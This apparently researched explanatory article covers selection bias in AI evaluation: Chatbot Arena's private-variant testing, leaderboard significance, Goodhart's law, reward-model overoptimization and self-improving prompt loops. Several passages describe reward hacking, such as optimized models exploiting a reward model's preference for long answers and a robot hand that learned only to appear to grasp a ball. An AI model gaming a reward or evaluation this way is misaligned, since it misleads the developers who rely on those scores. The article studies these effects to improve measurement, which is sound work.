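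The Arena team also reported that in its own simulation with identical variants, the gain was only about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes each. It argued that new votes after release eliminate the remaining bias, and that any larger gain must come from variants that really are better, which a benchmark is supposed to help developers find. *Feedback on Figure 7*, Arena's technical note, adds that the size of the gain in the original simulation depended entirely on an arbitrary choice of spread.

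Readers can use the revised paper by Singh and colleagues to separate noise from real differences. A rating based on 3,000 votes has a standard error of 347.4/√3000, or 6.3 points. Singh and colleagues calculate that picking the highest-rated of 50 identical variants adds about 18 points, all of it inflation, but their approximation is too high for so few variants. The average maximum of 50 normal draws gives a gain of 14 points, which is close to Arena's figure of 11.

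Suppose the variants' true ratings also vary, with a standard deviation of 20 points. Singh and colleagues put the gain at about 56 points, and the more exact calculation gives 47. By the shrinkage formula, 20²/(20² + 6.3²), or 91%, of the winner's lead over the average variant is real. About 4 of the 47 points are inflation, which is less than with identical variants because the better variants now tend to win.

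The Arena team is right about the large gains. Most of such a gain would be a real improvement in the rating, and fresh votes would confirm it. Singh and colleagues call the whole gain a bias, which conflates real improvement with selection bias. Their complaint about fairness is still valid, because a developer who enters one model competes against the best of another developer's 27.

Noise also inflates the top score more when there are fewer votes. At 1,000 votes the standard error is 11 points, and the highest-scoring of 27 identical variants would be overrated by about 22 points. If the rating pools new votes with the old ones, this inflation shrinks only gradually. Adding 2,000 new votes to 3,000 private ones would leave 60% of it.

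Meta's entry also showed that a real difference in ratings can mislead. Willison (2025), a software developer who blogs about AI, reprinted a statement in which the Arena team said Meta should have made it clearer that its experimental Llama 4 model was customized for human preference. Arena then added the publicly available version. Fresh votes on a customized model would confirm its high rating but would not measure the version that most people can use.

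The two sides also disagreed about openness. Singh and colleagues called the testing policy undisclosed and found no private variants from academic labs. Arena answered that it had published its policy on unreleased models in March 2024 and that any developer could use it. But it promised to state explicitly that developers may test several variants, and to mark some scores as provisional until 2,000 new votes had been cast.

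Arena's policy of 30 April 2026, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, keeps most of that promise. If a developer tested a model anonymously before releasing it, Arena marks the score as preliminary until "enough" fresh votes arrive, but the policy doesn't give a number. For early releases, the developer must confirm in writing that the tested model is the one it will release. A more recent version, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, has the same rules. Arena did not adopt the two main proposals by Singh and colleagues, to publish every variant's score and to set a public limit on the number of variants, such as three at a time. Developers can still test several variants and receive the results privately.

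### How many hidden variants a lead can survive

Outsiders can't count the hidden variants. In *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, Yang and Chen (2026) instead calculate how many variants a developer could have tried before its published lead over a given rival stopped being statistically significant.

The worst case is that all *k* variants are exactly as good as the rival, so that any lead is luck. Measure scores in units of their standard error. Let ρ be the correlation between the errors of two variants, and let G be the part of the error in the lead that all variants share. The probability that the best variant leads by more than *m* is then

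P(lead > m) = average over G of {1 − [Φ((m − G)/√(1 − ρ))]^k}.

For a given G, the term in square brackets is the chance that one variant stays below *m*. Raising it to the power *k* gives the chance that all *k* do. The lead survives *k* variants if this probability, evaluated at the observed lead, is at most 5%.

Correlation matters because variants that make the same errors don't provide separate chances to get a lucky score. If the correlation ρ is one, trying more variants has no effect. In Yang and Chen's scenarios, 27 correlated variants require the same correction as 5 to 19 independent ones.

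Measuring the right correlation is difficult. Yang and Chen tested five variants of a small Qwen model on MMLU, which has 14,042 questions, and GSM8K, which has 1,319. With all questions pooled, the variants' results had a correlation of about 0.90. But the leaderboard weights the two benchmarks equally, and the shorter GSM8K is much noisier, so it contributes 91% of the variance of the average. The correlation for that average was only 0.46, which leaves much more room for a variant to score highest by luck. It rose to 0.92 when Yang and Chen resampled whole MMLU subjects instead of single questions, so the answer depends on whether the benchmark is treated as a sample of questions or of subjects.

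One audit tested the 394 leads between neighbours in a ranking of 395 models from the first version of the Open LLM Leaderboard. Even without correcting for hidden variants, 391 of the leads were not statistically significant. The median lead was 0.17 standard errors, far below the 1.645 needed for significance. A one-place lead is therefore rarely good evidence that the higher-ranked model is better. The leaderboard may still separate good models from poor ones, because neighbours in a list this long are bound to be close.

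The top entry led by 2.61 standard errors, a one-sided p-value of 0.0045 if there was no selection. With a Bonferroni correction, which assumes nothing about correlation, the lead stays significant at the 0.05 level for up to 11 variants (0.05/0.0045). For it to stay significant with 27, every pair of variants would need a correlation of at least 0.69, or 0.85 after allowing for quantities that Yang and Chen had to estimate from the selected model's own data. Their measurements of public model families do not establish that a private family would reach that level. On the leaderboard's second version, a lead of 3.01 standard errors stayed significant under every correction they applied for 27 variants. The number 27 comes from Chatbot Arena, and nobody has shown that developers tested that many variants for the Open LLM Leaderboard.

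### Repeated use of the same test

Yang and Chen's guarantee applies to a fixed family of variants, so it does not cover a developer who sees a score, changes the model in response and tests it again. Researchers long feared that years of reusing test sets this way would make benchmark scores meaningless, but two studies from 2019 found less damage than expected.

Recht and colleagues built a new test set for ImageNet, a benchmark for recognizing objects in photographs, by following the original procedure as closely as they could. Models scored 11 to 14 percentage points lower on it. The order of the models stayed much the same, and gains on the old test went with even larger gains on the new one. If reuse of the old test had caused the drop, the newest models should have lost the most, because they had benefited most from tuning on it. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were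 probably slightly harder.

Roelofs and colleagues studied more than a hundred competitions on the website Kaggle. Entrants can check their progress on a public leaderboard many times, but a separate test set, used once, decides the final ranking. The researchers compared the public and final scores and found little evidence of substantial overfitting.

These results are compatible with the inflation that Xu and colleagues found, because the tests differ greatly in size. The standard ImageNet test has 50,000 images, so the standard error for a model with 75% accuracy is about 0.2 points. It is 1.8 points for the leaders of SWE-bench Verified and can exceed 6 points on a benchmark with 50 tasks.

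Developers can also now train on data from the leaderboard. Singh and colleagues trained models on a fixed budget and varied the share of the training data that came from Chatbot Arena. Raising that share from zero to 70% increased the win rate on ArenaHard, a test built from Arena prompts, from 23.5% to 49.9%, but had limited benefit on other tasks. Arena objected that ArenaHard is a fixed set of 500 prompts with an AI judge, so the result may not carry over to votes by real users. But many of those users send similar or identical prompts from one month to the next, so new votes would not reveal that a model had already learned to answer those prompts.

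## Selecting and optimizing AI systems against a noisy score

Developers also select on noisy scores while they build AI systems. They may have a language model write a thousand answers to a prompt and keep the one that a scoring program rates highest, or use a search program to try hundreds of instructions for a model and keep the one with the best test result. The score is a measurable proxy for the developer's goal. Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, is the observation that a statistical relationship tends to break down once people use it as a target.

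In 2018, David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant distinguished four variants of Goodhart's law, which *Embedded Agency* (2019) summarizes. Regressional Goodhart, the closest to the optimizer's curse, occurs whenever the proxy and the goal are less than perfectly correlated, because selecting for a high proxy also selects for a favourable error. A basketball team that picks players by height alone will get players who are, on average, less exceptional at basketball than in height.

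In the simplest model, the proxy is the goal plus an independent error. If the goal and the error are both normally distributed, the shrinkage formula gives the expected goal at each proxy value, with the goal in place of the true score. If the error has three times the variance of the goal, the expected goal rises by a quarter of a point for each extra point of proxy. Because the expected goal always rises with the proxy, optimizing harder never lowers it. *Embedded Agency* calls this "the easiest form of Goodhart to beat", since Bayes' rule gives the correction.

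### Why the error's tail matters

That reassuring result depends on the normal distribution. Suppose the goal is standard normal and the error follows Student's t distribution with three degrees of freedom, which is bell-shaped but produces extreme values far more often. The table compares this error with a normal error of the same variance, 3.

| Proxy value | Expected goal, normal error | Expected goal, Student-t error |
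|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.75 | 1.0 |
| 6 | 1.5 | 0.7 |
| 12 | 3.0 | 0.34 |

With the Student-t error, the expected goal peaks at a proxy value a little above 3 and then falls. A standard normal goal exceeds 6 about once in a billion draws, while the Student-t error exceeds 6 about once in 200. A candidate with a proxy value of 6 is therefore nearly always an ordinary candidate with a large error. As the proxy value grows further, the expected goal approaches zero, the average for candidates picked at random.

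*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) works out several such cases. If the goal is bounded and the error has an exponential tail, the goal rises to a plateau and stays there under further optimization. If the error instead follows a power law, which has a heavier tail, the goal rises and then falls back to the average of unselected candidates. When both the goal and the error follow power laws, the outcome depends on which has the heavier tail. If the goal does, the proxy remains an excellent guide however hard one optimizes.

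For a bounded goal with power-law error, they give a rough limit on selection. Keeping a smaller fraction of the candidates than √(1/ρ² − 1) may be counterproductive, where ρ is the overall correlation between proxy and goal. With a correlation of 0.99, the limit is the top 14%. Safely keeping only the top 1% would require a correlation of 0.99995. The limit is much looser in their example with a power-law goal, where selection became harmful only at about the top one in four million candidates.

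Independent errors of this kind can remove all the benefit of selection, but they don't make the expected value of the goal lower than random choice would. Errors that depend on the goal can push it below that level. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a case in which the error averages zero and has the same variance at every value of the goal, but its tails are heaviest for the worst candidates. As selection gets stronger in this case, the expected value of the goal falls without limit.

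Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, show that when the goal and the error are jointly normal and the goal varies more than the error, the expected goal still rises without limit as selection gets stronger, whatever their correlation. They also give a heavy-tailed example in which the largest errors occur when the goal is near zero, its lowest possible value, so selection drives the goal to that minimum. Here a lighter error tail makes the goal fall faster, so the heaviness of the tail is not enough to measure the danger.

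### Optimizing against a reward model

Many developers train language models with a reward model, a network that predicts which of two answers people would prefer. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured what happens as optimization against a reward model gets stronger. Human labels were too expensive, so they used the choices of a large "gold" reward model instead. They trained smaller proxy reward models on those choices, then optimized answers against the proxies.

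One of their methods was best-of-*n* sampling, which generates *n* answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. The gold reward first rose and then fell, following the curve

gold reward = d(α − βd), with d² = log n − (n − 1)/n.

Here *d* measures how far the selection moves the answers from the model's usual output, and α and β depend on the reward model. The peak is at d = α/(2β). Gao and colleagues chose this formula using values of *n* up to 1,000, then confirmed that it held up to 60,000. Reinforcement learning produced a similar rise and fall. Larger proxy models and more training data reduced the damage.

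Normal error, whether independent or correlated, cannot explain the fall, because the expected goal is still a linear function of the proxy. Gao and colleagues concluded that the errors had some other distribution or that another kind of Goodhart effect was involved. They mainly suspected extremal Goodhart, in which optimization goes beyond the range where the proxy and the goal are correlated. For example, a reward model may learn from ordinary answers that longer ones are better, and then give high scores to answers that are far too long.

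Later work has looked for the conditions that produce a fall. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, studied a common safeguard, a penalty for moving too far from the original model. They proved that if the reward error is heavy-tailed, some models can earn arbitrarily high reward under this penalty while being no more useful than the original. But the reward models they measured seemed to have light tails. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) finds that best-of-*n* avoids the severe form of this failure for a broad class of reward distributions, because its achievable reward grows only with a power of log *n*.

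A fall doesn't require heavy tails if the answers are simply right or wrong. Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, assume that right and wrong answers both have normally distributed scores. If right answers score higher on average but wrong answers vary more, accuracy first improves with *n* and then sinks towards zero, because the most extreme scores belong to wrong answers. The best wrong answer catches up with the best right one at roughly

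n = exp[(μ_c − μ_w)² / 2(σ_w − σ_c)²],

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the scores for correct (c) and wrong (w) answers. Suppose that the means are 1 point apart and σ_c is 1. If σ_w is 1.25, this happens at about 3,000 samples, but if it is 1.5, seven are enough. The error here depends on the goal, which the simple model of regressional Goodhart rules out.

More preference data raises the peak gold reward, with diminishing returns. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) varied the number of preference comparisons from 600 to 300,000 and found that the highest gold reward grew like the square root of the logarithm of that number. A plain logarithm fitted almost as well (R² of 0.990 against 0.992), so the exact form is uncertain. A survey, *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), reports that methods that train directly on preferences, with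 no separate reward model, degrade similarly. Retraining the reward model on new human feedback slows the decline, but each round helps less than the last.

### Systems that rewrite their own instructions

*The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026) provides the most detailed evidence on repeated selection. In its main experiments, a small Qwen language model receives its current instruction and four of its mistakes, then writes four new versions of the instruction. The loop scores these on a selection set and adopts the best one if it beats the current instruction, a rule called greedy acceptance. The loop runs for 20 generations with the same selection items. Hu and Tang also score instructions on 600 held-out items. The tasks are sorting questions by type (TREC), sorting bank customers' messages (Banking77) and solving school mathematics problems (GSM8K).

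The starting instruction was a single sentence such as "Classify the question", and the first rewrite often improved on it. After that, only 4% to 39% of rewrites were better than the instruction they would replace, depending on the setting. The average rewrite lowered held-out accuracy by 0.2 to 13.5 points.

When most changes are harmful, ordinary noise in the score can lead to accepting changes that make a system worse. Suppose that a rewrite changes the true score by μ on average, with a standard deviation of *s*, and that the measured change has an independent error of standard deviation *e*. By the shrinkage formula, the expected improvement is positive only if the measured gain exceeds −μ*e*²/*s*². If rewrites lose 5 points on average with a standard deviation of 5, and testing on 16 items gives an error of about 8 points, the measured gain must exceed 12.8 points to justify adopting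 a rewrite. With 256 items, the error is 2 points and the threshold is only 0.8. Greedy acceptance uses a threshold of zero in both cases. Hu and Tang show that if all rewrites are equally harmful and each generation is tested on fresh items, true performance declines while every accepted change appears to be an improvement.

They then ran a pre-registered study of four combinations of model and task, with eight runs of each. When the loop selected on 16 items, the final instruction's score was inflated by 13 to 20 points on average, depending on the combination. With 256 items, the average inflation was between 1 and 5 points.

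The effect on real performance was less consistent. On TREC, the larger selection set raised the held-out gain from 13.7 to 24.2 points for a 1.5-billion-parameter model and from 14.0 to 20.4 points for a 7-billion-parameter model. On GSM8K, it made no clear difference, and no version of the loop gained more than 3.1 points. On Banking77, loops with 16 items raised their selection score by 12.5 points but ended 0.6 points below the starting instruction on held-out items, though the 0.6-point drop was well within the noise.

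Stricter acceptance rules did not help over whole runs. A Bayesian rule using estimates of μ and *s* from earlier pilot runs ended 2.1 points below greedy acceptance with 16 items (95% interval −4.3 to 0.1). A rule that chose on half of the items and confirmed on the other half ended 1.6 points below, a difference that could also be noise. Requiring statistical significance lowered scores on TREC by 7.4 points for the smaller model and 12.3 points for the larger one, because it rejected many real improvements.

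Greedy acceptance may also be stricter than it looks, because an instruction selected partly by luck has an inflated score that every later rewrite must beat on the same items. Hu and Tang call this possible mechanism lock-in. With 16 items, the measured gains from changes accepted against an already selected instruction were 5.2 points too high, compared with 9.7 points in a model that assumes fresh items. The smaller overstatement is consistent with lock-in, but the experiment does not isolate lock-in as the cause.

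The bias also appears in established optimization programs. GEPA, which rewrites a system's instructions after examining its failures, started from its own best earlier program and used 16 validation items. Its validation scores rose by 25 points on both TREC and Banking77, but its held-out scores rose by only 1.6 and 4.1 points, respectively. Larger validation sets did not clearly improve GEPA's final programs, since a smaller set let it try about ten times as many candidates on the same budget. A developer may therefore reasonably search with a small set, as long as they don't report the search score as the result.

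To report the gain, Hu and Tang recommend scoring the first and current instructions on items that the loop never uses for selection. Using 64 such items removed the average bias in the reported gain and cut its typical error from 15.5 points to 5.7. Measuring a gain of a few points would take a few hundred items. Their experiments covered only instructions, used models of at most 27 billion parameters, and included no coding or agent tasks, so the size of the bias in larger self-improving systems is unknown.

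### Evaluating the whole procedure

A developer who will repeat a search may care less about one winning instruction than about how well the procedure of searching and deploying does on average. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, propose a method called SIREN for this. It starts after the search has ended, with a frozen shortlist of candidates and a separate pool of test items:

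1. Split the pool at random into a scoring half and a held-out half.
2. Use the scoring half to give each candidate a weight, with higher scores getting more weight.
3. Average the candidates' held-out scores using those weights.
4. Repeat this for ten splits and average the results.

A bootstrap that randomly reweights the test items gives confidence intervals without rerunning the search. The weights on the candidates have to change smoothly with their scores. If the method simply picked the top candidate, a tiny change in the data could switch the winner. In a simulation with near ties, picking the top candidate reduced the coverage of the intervals from around 95% to 89.8%.

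Xu, Zhang and colleagues tested SIREN on mathematics and law questions with 11 open models and two search programs. For each combination of subject and search program, the winner's raw score was on average 1.0 to 3.1 points above their reference value, while SIREN's estimate was on average within 0.2 points of it. In one combination, the raw score correctly showed whether tuning beat the default prompt in 21 of 44 cases, while SIREN did so in 42. In another combination, both were correct in 40 cases.

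This comparison favours SIREN because the reference value uses SIREN's own weighting rule. The main experiments weight each candidate in proportion to exp(score), with scores between 0 and 1. A candidate with 35% accuracy gets only about 1.1 times the weight of one with 25%, so the result is close to a plain average of the shortlist. A developer who will deploy the top candidate needs an estimate for the rule that picks it. The formal guarantee also treats the shortlist as fixed, so it does not cover how much the results would vary if someone reran the whole search.

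### When reusing the test is safe

Selection can make a later test more cautious, as lock-in suggests. *When the Winner's Curse Protects* (Chen and Li, 2026) considers a developer who picks the best of several models on a selection set, trains an update of it on other data, and tests whether the update is better than its parent. The measured gain is the update's score minus the parent's. If both models are scored on the selection items, the parent's luck makes its score too high and the gain too small.

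In the experiments, the selected parents' scores were inflated by 1.3 to 3.3 points on average. The updates' scores carried over only part of this inflation, so the measured gains were 1.1 to 1.8 points too low. However, reusing items requires fewer new evaluations. The parent's answers are already known, so 256 new evaluations give 256 comparisons. On fresh items they give only 128, because the parent must be evaluated too.

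Underestimating the gain on average does not by itself limit false positives, so Chen and Li prove a stronger result for an exact test. The test counts repairs, which are items the parent got wrong and the update got right, and regressions, which are the reverse. If the update is no better, a repair is at most as likely as a regression. A fair coin gives 15 or more heads in 20 flips 2.1% of the time, so an update with 15 repairs and 5 regressions passes at the 5% level. With 14 repairs and 6 regressions, the probability is 5.8% and the update fails.

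Selection only makes the test more conservative. If a regression is changed to a repair, the parent now has that item wrong, which lowers its score and its chance of having been selected. An excess of repairs is therefore no more likely among selected parents than it would be without selection. This holds however the candidates' errors are correlated.

The proof requires independent items, the same right-or-wrong scoring in both steps, and a parent chosen only for having the highest score. The developer must also fix the training recipe for every possible update before seeing the selection scores. Hu and Tang's loops violate the last condition because they choose the best of several rewrites on the same items. The guarantee covers only one update, so errors can accumulate over many.

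One test used 48 updates for Banking77, half of them intended as improvements and half trained in ways meant to cause harm. The reuse method accepted 22 of the 24 intended improvements and none of the harmful updates. A test on fresh items with the same budget accepted 21 of the intended improvements and also rejected every harmful update. On a second task, fresh items did slightly better. Reuse had a clearer advantage in 112 older cases with beneficial updates, where it accepted 99 and the fresh test accepted 86, but that comparison was retrospective.

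### Errors that fresh data repeats

Held-out items correct for sampling luck because their random errors are new, but they do not correct an error built into the proxy. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin, 2026) demonstrates this for decision rules, such as rules for choosing a patient's treatment or the city to send a refugee to. Researchers often fit a statistical model to past outcomes, use it to find the best rule, and then use a model to estimate how much that rule would help.

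In a version of their simplest example, the benefit of a treatment rises in proportion to the dose, reaches 100 at a dose of 0.99, and then drops to zero at a dose of 1. An analyst has unlimited, error-free data on random doses and fits a straight line through the origin. The line is very accurate for most doses, and its typical error is less than 6 points. But it predicts the highest benefit, 99.5, at a dose of 1, where the true benefit is zero. Splitting the data does not help, because a second model fitted to the other half gives the same line.

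Bastani and colleagues also simulated the assignment of refugees to cities, with data built so that no rule could raise employment above the level from random assignment. The usual method still reported gains of around 60%. Published studies of real refugee data had reported gains of 22% to 75%. The simulation shows that the method can produce such figures when there is no gain, though it does not prove the published gains false. A valid alternative uses the actual outcomes of people whose past assignment matched the new rule, with weights based on how likely that assignment was. It requires known assignment probabilities, and its estimates can be very noisy.

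Reward models can fail in the same way. If a proxy reward model overrates long answers, it will also overrate them on fresh prompts, and a held-out test that uses its scores will show an improvement that isn't there. Gao and colleagues could see the decline only because they had the gold model's scores. With real users, a developer would need human judgements of the optimized answers, which can also have systematic errors. For example, Gao and colleagues mention a robot hand, trained on human feedback, that learned only to look as if it was grasping a ball.
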